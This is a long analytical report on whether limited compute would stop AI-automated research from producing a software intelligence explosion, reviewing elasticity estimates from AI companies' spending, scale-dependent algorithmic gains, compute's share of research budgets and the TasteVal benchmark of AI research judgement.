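| 0.5% | 4.2-fold | no end in the model |
| 1% | no end in the model | no end in the model |

If r is 3, a small fall in the compute needed per experiment is enough to turn a brief acceleration into a very long one. If r is 1.4, e has to be above about 0.7 for the acceleration to last. A sceptic therefore doesn't need to show that only near-frontier experiments matter, and Davidson doesn't need the compute per experiment to fall as fast as the compute per AI worker.

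There is little direct evidence on e. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it was still unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

### Whether the near-frontier version proves too much

Davidson's main objection to the near-frontier version of the bottleneck argument was that it "proves too much". Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it hadn't.

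This is a strong argument against the extreme case, in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments, but it is weaker if researchers and experiments are moderate complements. A company is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run itself, and Davidson later guessed that this number had fallen only a little, or perhaps not at all. He estimated that effective labour grew about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If the two inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, labour's share of the marginal gain would have fallen from 72% to 50%, which Davidson found roughly realistic. When the input is raw compute instead of experiments, the same ρ implies that researchers were almost useless in 2012.

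The near-frontier version also explains why companies kept spending heavily on compute as chips got cheaper. Training runs were growing, so companies had to buy more compute just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

But this better fit creates a problem for the sceptic. If the number of near-frontier experiments barely changed, the past decade already shows what happens when labour grows and experiments don't. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates equivalent to about threefold a year for software efficiency and 2.3-fold for labour. Ho and Whitfill attributed much of that progress to growing research compute, and so got effective returns below 1. In the near-frontier version, the growing compute added no near-frontier experiments, so labour accounts for all the progress. Software efficiency then doubled about 1.3 times for each doubling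 of labour. This is also a new calculation, and it assumes steady growth. Anything above 1 is enough for the loop to accelerate at first, although if labour and experiments are complements, the acceleration would fade as labour outgrew experiments.

The figure of 1.3 assumes that software would have progressed just as fast if training runs had stayed the same size.

### Gains that came from larger training runs

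In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that assumption. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

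They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and more than 350-fold for those of 2023.

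The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting the balance between model size and training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

A company could therefore appear to make steady software progress without discovering anything. In one of the team's examples, a developer trains the same type of transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency rises by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. This undermines Davidson's appeal to continued progress because, as Chan and colleagues argued, larger training runs may account for some of that progress.

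Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, but only about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations per run, which is tiny by current standards. Almost all of that slower progress came from the one-off switch to transformers. If progress at fixed compute is about half as fast as the usual estimates, the 1.3 above would drop to about 0.7, and the loop would slow down from the start.

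The correction is very rough. Forethought took its figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the reconstructed total has changed a lot between versions. A listing of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90%, and it remained a majority when the team varied the measured difference in scaling by a quarter in either direction. But all of this depends on extrapolating from very small models by several orders of magnitude.

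The team ran no experiments on training data, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress. The newest innovations the team tested were from 2023, before reasoning models. Nobody has cleanly measured whether the reinforcement learning behind those models also depends on scale, but Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes.

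The paper may understate the effect of scale by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increased with scale, one finding a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Researchers may be able to discover an idea in small experiments even if it helps more at larger scale. The more often they can, the smaller useful experiments can be.

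*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help only large models and do little for small ones, or even make them worse. The paper puts the transformer and mixture-of-experts models in the compute-dependent group. It estimates from published results that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50.

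The team also tested several changes on small GPT-style models of two sizes. Three compute-independent changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

Henry Josephson, a member of the team, applied these results to the software intelligence explosion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency to compute-dependent advances, and argued that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. Davidson had pointed out that progress continued with fewer near-frontier experiments. Josephson replied that the experiments leading companies now call "small", on a few hundred top-end chips, use far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. These mid-sized experiments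 may be large enough to reveal compute-dependent gains without using much of a company's total compute.

If Josephson is right about this, the absolute size of an experiment matters, not its size relative to the largest run. A company with a fixed number of chips could still run as many mid-sized experiments as before, but it would lose the year-to-year growth in experiment size that continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

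In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, one reader called the historical claim false, arguing that researchers had first developed the three largest advances discussed with about 10^19 operations or less. Those advances were the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention (a way of saving memory). One modern chip can do that many operations in about an hour, and a current frontier training run uses roughly ten million times as many. The commenter also noted that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance the team had tested, and that the team measured its effect on training even though its purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run. Simple arithmetic would have been enough to predict the memory savings in large models.

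These criticisms are largely correct. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may often find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. Their classification of the transformer as compute-dependent also fits poorly with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the transformer beat the LSTM even in very small models, though its advantage grew with scale.

However, 10^19 operations was not small in 2017. The larger version of the original transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, about 2% of the 1.2 × 10^21 used by a rival translation system that Sanderson and colleagues compare it with. That would make the transformer run near-frontier by the 1% standard if the rival system marked the frontier in translation. The example shows that an idea found at 10^19 operations can still work in runs ten million times larger, but not that researchers can keep finding such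 ideas with experiments that small. The three advances are also among the most successful in the field's history, and the commenter acknowledged that large improvements are probably easier to spot than typical ones.

The main question is whether researchers can predict an idea's value at large scale, even if it looks weak at small scale. They can test it at several small sizes, fit a curve and extend it. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues used the same method to estimate the transformer's advantage in 2023, and their figure for 2017 was close to earlier estimates. Their study gives sceptics evidence that gains depend on scale, but it also shows how small experiments can reveal that dependence.

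Extrapolation can fail, though. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small training runs to work out how to divide compute between model size and data, and their formula gave too little weight to data. A team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the original models and partly to mistakes in the analysis, such as leaving out some of the parameters. More careful thinking could have avoided the analytical mistakes, and abundant AI labour might help prevent them. It might help less with patterns that change with scale. Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

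In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better extrapolation means a higher x. They note that a constant x doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, x would rise tenfold. With a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling on research speed would rise from 5.7 to 57. Each further tenfold gain would require still smaller experiments, and the historical cases don't show how small experiments can get while remaining as informative.

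### Research aimed at small training runs

Cunningham and colleagues consider two explanations for why past gains depended on scale. In the first, the only methods left to discover are ones that need large scale. Their extreme model of this sets capabilities equal to min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capabilities are 10,000, and doubling A adds nothing unless T also rises. In the usual model, where capabilities equal A · T, doubling A would double capabilities. If the extreme model were right, even a huge number of AI researchers would soon run out of useful improvements with a fixed supply of chips.

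In the second, researchers found methods that suit large runs because companies were rapidly scaling up and wanted them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have had reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, but AI researchers would have to look for different kinds of methods than the field has so far.

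DeepSeek offers some evidence that a shortage of chips can redirect research. Under American export controls, the Chinese company trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in their training data. And as Josephson points out, DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent, so the company had made large-scale training more efficient but still needed it.

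Forethought adds that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make a new set of ideas workable, and researchers have had little time to explore the most recent set. If an explosion began after runs had reached 10^32 operations, AI systems might find many methods that are useless at today's scale of about 10^27. On this view, the outcome depends partly on when compute stops growing and on how many ideas human researchers have already used up at that scale.

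## Estimates from AI companies' spending on staff and compute

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI companies' data. To work out how easily companies could use one in place of the other, they studied how four of them responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. By contrast, factory data cover the wrong industry, and the history of AI since 2012 gives only a rough test of how well thinking can replace compute.

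### How a company's choices reveal the elasticity

The method assumes that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. Such a company moves money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either yields the same amount of research. With a CES function, this condition becomes

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(a/(1 − a)) + σ · ln(w/p)

where

- K is research compute and H is the number of staff;
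- w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute;
- a is the compute weight.

The first term on the right is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. It is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise one percent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant so that permanent differences between companies wouldn't affect the slope.

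The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require measuring how much progress the research produced. But it assumes that AI systems did none of the research. Whitfill and Wu considered this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

They also estimated a version in which the second input is near-frontier experiments, whose number depends on research compute divided by training compute. Each experiment then costs more as training runs grow, and the equation gains a term:

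ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln(K_train)

### Where the data came from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. One observation per company per year would make 25, but the paper's tables report 27. No public source has all the numbers, so Whitfill and Wu guessed or extrapolated many of them.

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
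|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Same ratio for every company and year |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Outside those accounts, a good deal of guesswork |
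| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates, per calculation | Guesswork about which chips each company used |

### Two opposite answers

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and research speed would have no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, they estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is within one standard error of zero. At zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

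These standard errors don't account for mistakes in the data. When Whitfill and Wu added random errors to every variable to account for them, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. The top of the second interval, 0.7, matches the elasticity that Erdil and Barnett took from factories.

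The same data can support both answers. Suppose that over several years a company's staff grows tenfold, its research compute and training runs both grow 1,000-fold, wages stay the same, and the price of compute falls to a tenth.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Amount per employee | Rises 100-fold | Falls to a tenth |
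| Spending relative to wages | Rises tenfold | Rises tenfold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, the company chose to rely on it more, as firms do with substitutes. If experiments were getting more expensive, the company paid more because it couldn't do without them, as firms do with complements. A commenter on the forum version of the paper gave much the same explanation, and Whitfill agreed. The commenter added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which made the evidence against an explosion weaker than expected.

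Most of the paper's checks left the contrast intact.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute (standard error) | σ, near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
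| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity below 1. The estimate in the last row, which uses raw compute, is below 1, although the paper describes its results as "qualitatively similar" throughout.

### Which version fits better

In the forum post, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier-experiments version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changed the estimate enormously. They cautioned in a footnote that this test was "far from airtight", because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but said the evidence hadn't changed their views by a huge amount.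 The paper, dated 16 August 2025, doesn't favor either version and notes that the data for raw compute are better.

Errors in the training compute figures also weaken the test. Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute as one third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the near-frontier equation. Any error in those figures therefore appears on both sides as well, which will make the added variable seem to matter even if the raw-compute version is correct.

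By the same algebra, the training compute on the left cancels against the training compute on the right, leaving only headcount to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1% more staff for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, so hiring barely responded to relative prices. That could be because experiments and researchers are complements, but a company racing to expand might hire in the same way whatever the elasticity was.

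The paper acknowledges that the fixed ratio could badly distort the near-frontier estimate in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate therefore uses no data on experiments.

By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, had called these findings "inconclusive", which is a fair description. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the paper only for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour.

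### The missing research compute

The ratio of one third comes from press reports that put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training. Because OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over several years, Epoch AI guesses that the company used about $2 billion of it that year.

Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that the real ratio is much higher. If final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's compute spending on research and development, the company spent about $9 on compute for other research and development for every dollar on final runs. The figure is about $7 for Z.ai and about $3.40 for MiniMax. Whitfill and Wu's training data describe final runs, so by these estimates their ratio of one third is too low by a factor of 10 to 30.

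Another commenter had already noticed the gap between the paper's estimates and reported spending. By the paper's method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for research over 2023 and 2024, which would cost around $30 million, but OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The commenter also noted that $3 billion would pay for training about fifty models the size of GPT-4, so much of the "training" budget was probably spent on experiments.

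Wu replied that this needn't affect σ, and Whitfill later spelled out why. If true research compute is always q times the estimate, taking logarithms turns q into an added constant, ln q, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. The reply is correct as long as q doesn't vary with relative prices. Whitfill accepted that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the results, because it showed how little outsiders know about the way companies classify their compute.

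There is some reason to think q changed. Denain and Wu argue that a company at the frontier has to explore many directions, whereas one catching up can copy what works and use more of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is thin. But OpenAI and DeepMind, which supply most of the observations, changed greatly between 2014 and 2024, and their need for experiments may have changed too.

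In the invented example, if research compute had grown 3,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, σ would be about 2.5 for raw compute and 0.26 for near-frontier experiments. A growing emphasis on experiments would therefore widen the gap between the two estimates. If the number of near-frontier experiments had instead halved, the near-frontier estimate would be 0.65.

### Allowing for better software

If better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, the effective price of compute has fallen even faster than rental prices, which also affects the estimate. Whitfill accepted this in the forum discussion. Assuming that software efficiency doubled every eight months, he re-estimated σ for raw compute at 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The last row of the table of checks has the same numbers and probably comes from the same calculation. The near-frontier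 version doesn't need this adjustment, because software efficiency cancels out.

The fall from 2.58 to 0.89, which appears to be a major concession to the sceptics, seems to result from an algebra error. Better software lowers the price of effective compute and also gives the company more of it per employee, but the re-estimate adjusts only the price.

Suppose software efficiency also rises tenfold in the invented example. Effective compute then becomes 100 times cheaper relative to wages, and effective compute per employee rises 1,000-fold, so σ is 1.5. Adjusting only the price would give a σ of 1. When every series follows a steady trend, adjusting both moves an estimate of 2.58 towards 1 but can't take it below 1. On that assumption, the two published estimates imply that adjusting both would give about 1.5. This is a new calculation, and anyone with the underlying data could do a proper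 one.

If better software increases the number of experiments as well as the number of AI workers, an explosion no longer requires labor and compute to be substitutes, so the correction matters less than it might seem.

### Hidden costs and common trends

The method also depends on companies minimising costs at the prices Whitfill and Wu measured. One commenter doubted this. They guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much research from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times as much from doubling its chips, yet it spent far more on chips. They estimated that the ratio of spending differed from the ratio of benefits by a factor of nine.

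The commenter suggested several explanations:

- The main cost of hiring may be training and managing newcomers, especially at a company that is growing very fast.
- Employees receive much of their pay in shares, whose value had risen hundreds of times since 2017.
- Companies may get compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, on terms that differ from market prices.
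- They may buy chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready for automated research later.

Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $0.70 on salaries for each dollar of research compute, a less lopsided split than the commenter had assumed. If the commenter's other guesses are kept, this reduces the mismatch from a factor of nine to about 3.6. But he agreed that the cost of hiring quickly and bulk discounts on chips could both have changed over the period, which would bias σ. He suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the equation to partly correct for this.

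If the hidden cost of staff had doubled in the invented example, labour would have become 20 times more expensive relative to compute, not 10 times, and σ for raw compute would be about 1.5 instead of 2. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 may be too high for this reason.

A related problem is that almost everything in the data rises together. Over these years AI companies discovered that larger models work better, which gave them a reason to buy more compute per researcher regardless of its price. In the equation, that extra buying would look like a response to price. Economists face the same problem with national statistics.

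Whitfill and Wu tried to address this problem by using local wages to predict relative prices, reasoning that wages in London or San Francisco don't affect how AI research works. The results barely changed. But much of the movement in relative prices came from cheaper chips, which all the companies could buy, so local wages can't account for much of that movement. With only four companies, ordinary standard errors are also likely to understate the uncertainty.

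### Compute's share of research spending

Spending data are more informative about the compute weight, a. For a company that minimises costs, a equals compute's share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill used this share in their 2025 post for Epoch AI to estimate whether a software intelligence explosion could get started.

They began with the growth equation. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must exactly offset the growth in research effort, and r, the returns to software research, is the ratio of the two growth rates:

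r = g_A / [a · g_K + (1 − a) · g_L]

Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_K that of research compute and g_L that of staff. Ho and Whitfill used continuous annual rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, which correspond to growth of about 3-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year.

The estimate of a, compute's share of spending on compute and staff, starts with OpenAI's 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives 59%. Counting only research staff, adding pay in stock and using a broader definition of research spending raises it to about 75%. The final value is 67%, the average of the two. With that value, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96.

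That r applies when compute and labour grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so under Cobb–Douglas the effective return is (1 − a) · r. With a at two thirds, this is a third of r, or about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were all above 1, but they too fell below 1 when divided by three.

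The division by three doesn't depend entirely on Cobb–Douglas, because labour's share starts at 1 − a whatever the elasticity is.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all methods of improving a model. The table gives the result for threefold progress, which Ho and Whitfill assumed, and for tenfold.

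| Compute weight | r, software improving threefold a year | Effective return | r, software improving tenfold a year | Effective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 0.51 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 59% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| 67% | 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.94 | 0.48 |

With threefold progress, the loop would accelerate from the start only if the compute weight were below about 16%, which is hard to reconcile with any company's accounts. With tenfold progress, the threshold rises to about 53%.

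Whether the acceleration starts then depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. If r is 2 and the estimate of 2.58 for σ is correct, labour's share rises as AI workers multiply, and tripling labour is enough to start the acceleration even with a compute weight of two thirds. If σ is below 1, labour's share falls as AI workers multiply, and the acceleration never starts.

Two problems with the inputs bias the estimate of r in opposite directions. Ho and Whitfill estimated the growth of research compute from OpenAI's spending, but computing power grew faster than spending because chips got cheaper per calculation. Correcting for this would lower r. They also left out research done elsewhere, such as at universities, although OpenAI has often built on it. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

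### Newer figures for the compute share

The 67% figure was based on one company's reported budget. More data became available in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai went public and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports about Anthropic. The last column below combines Epoch AI's figures with Denain and Wu's estimates of spending on final training runs, though the two sets cover slightly different periods.

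| Company | Compute for research and development | Staff | Compute share | Compute share without final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 70% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% | unknown |

These shares are close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate but probably a little low, because the staff figures include people who do no research.

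If everything except final training runs was research, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, and compute's share of its research spending rises to 87%. But that share counts only salaries as staff costs, and Whitfill and Wu assumed salaries make up 40% of AI researchers' total pay. On that assumption, OpenAI's staff costs would be $1.75 billion and compute's share would fall back to 72%.

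The evidence for a compute weight of about 70% is fairly good if companies know what they are doing. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when a company doesn't truly minimise costs, its budget reveals what it believes each input is worth. The commenter who thought Anthropic would gain much more from extra researchers than from extra chips implied a compute weight of about 29%. At that weight, the effective return would be 0.8 with threefold software progress and 1.7 with tenfold, so the result depends heavily on whether companies buy chips mainly for research.

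Budgets are also becoming harder to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. These systems do cognitive labour, so a company's compute spending no longer covers only experiments. Anyone who repeats Whitfill and Wu's study with 2026 data will have to separate the two kinds of spending.

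### Data that companies could publish

Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that a lack of reliable spending data was the main limit on their work, and hoped that more companies would soon go public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public step towards this, on 26 October. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill used a rate between the two, 3.7-fold.

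Total spending doesn't reveal how much went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish:

- staff numbers, divided by seniority and between researchers and engineers;
- spending on experiments, by type of research and over time;
- spending on running AI systems for research, on which they found no data at all;
- the training compute of models released since 2024, to measure software progress;
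- total research spending, with a price index that accounts for compute getting cheaper while wages don't.

These figures would greatly improve the estimates of a and r. To measure σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. Ho and Whitfill had proposed a similar experiment with compute budgets. Because such experiments would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest two cheaper options. A company could use AI workers instead of people, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

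The survey would be a good way to check the compute weight but a poor way to estimate σ, because doubling labour has almost the same effect whether σ is 0.7 or 1. With a hundred times the labour and a compute weight of one half, research would go 3.7 times faster if σ is 0.7 and 10 times faster if σ is 1. A company could create these conditions by giving some teams a hundred times as many AI workers as others, with the same budget for experiments.

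## Smarter and faster researchers in place of more compute

A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour could mean a hundred times as many AI workers, but it could also mean workers who think faster or have better judgement. The CES function combines all of these in one quantity, L, although they ease a shortage of compute to very different degrees. Extra workers can look into more ideas, but they have to share the same chips. Faster workers spend less time between experiments. Workers with better judgement may need fewer experiments to make the same discovery.

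Estimates from factories show only the effect of adding more workers. In his Forethought note, Davidson called this "a very big drawback", because research depends so much on how clever the researchers are. Oberfield and Raval even adjusted their estimate for education and experience, which removes some of the differences in worker quality.

How much better judgement helps depends on where it enters the formula. Let q be the quality of judgement, with today's level equal to 1. If better judgement is only as good as having more workers, research effort is F(K, q · L) and the ceiling stays where it was. If it lets researchers learn more from each unit of compute, research effort is F(q · K, L) and

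ceiling = q · a^(1/ρ)

With a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4, doubling q raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3. The acceleration can continue even if labour and compute are strong complements, as long as q keeps rising.

### How better judgement saves compute

According to Davidson's note, a company with abundant thinking could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop them early, improve every piece of software involved, and come up with better ideas to test.

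Such savings multiply. In this invented example, a company tests 100 ideas, five of which work, and each test uses one unit of compute.

| Change, added to those above it | Ideas tested | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Researchers discard most bad ideas without testing them | 25 | 25 |
| They stop failing tests a fifth of the way through | 25 | 9 |
| Better code doubles the speed of every test | 25 | 4.5 |
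| Each test is half the size | 25 | 2.25 |

The company still finds all five good ideas, with about a 44th of the compute. But the saving could not exceed 80-fold, because confirming the five good ideas would take 1.25 units even if its researchers could pick them out in advance. To save more, the company would need even smaller tests or ideas that each achieve more. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that improving code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

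### Whether a ceiling below ten is plausible

After thinking through this list and discussing it with AI researchers, Davidson concluded that a ceiling below 10 was implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With a compute weight of one half, these ceilings correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. This was his main reason for thinking ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He inferred the elasticity from a judgement about the limit on progress, the reverse of Epoch AI's approach.

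His inference depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two thirds, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.18, and a ceiling of 30 to a ρ of −0.12. Some of the values of ρ he considered most likely would then imply ceilings he found implausible.

Davidson acknowledged that a sceptic could argue that the gains from better research have a low ceiling. Leading companies' researchers may already choose their experiments well, and the possible savings overlap, since a company that rarely tests bad ideas has few failing experiments to stop early. But as with the company of slow thinkers, the sceptic then has to explain why the gains would run out so soon above the human level.

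Davidson also cited a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress. They asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. With ρ = −0.4 and a compute weight of one half, even unlimited labour could make progress only 5.7 times faster, so anyone who accepts the survey's median guess has to reject that version of the model.

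But the survey is weak evidence. Eight people guessed about a company none of them had seen, and researchers may overrate how much good researchers matter. Real companies already employ some of the best people, so the gain over today's pace would be smaller than the gain over a company of median researchers.

### Measuring judgement with a fixed compute budget

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the value of judgement experimentally. An AI model acting as the researcher decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but it can't write or run the code. A second AI system, the same one in every run, does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The model's own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

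The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task.

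A model has a "compute multiplier" of 2 if it needs 20 hours of computation to match a score for which the best expert needed 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Changing only the researcher, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of about 85.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The trends can differ because the later hours of an attempt often add little, so a model that matches the expert in half the time may not get much further in the rest. The compute multiplier is the more relevant measure for the growth equation because the equation already uses φ to account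 for progress getting harder.

One of their side experiments comes close to measuring how well thinking replaces compute. They ran an older model, Opus 5.0, with four different amounts of thinking, and its compute multiplier rose with each increase. At the highest level, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its highest ordinary setting, but raised total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the last increase may not have helped.

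A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. Compared with guessing that the last score would repeat, the best models removed about half of the avoidable error. If the trend continues, models will remove 90% of it by October 2030, which is much slower progress than a doubling every three months.

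### From eight tasks to a whole laboratory

If a whole company became 2.3 times as efficient with its experiments, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to 13, above the level Davidson considered implausibly low. Eight small tasks can't show that this would happen. A model's compute multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different average. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

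The experiments are also tiny. Forty hours on an H100 allows roughly 10^20 operations, about a millionth of a frontier training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. TasteVal can't test whether a model would recognise the value of such a method, so it provides little evidence about near-frontier experiments, the kind the more careful sceptics consider scarce.

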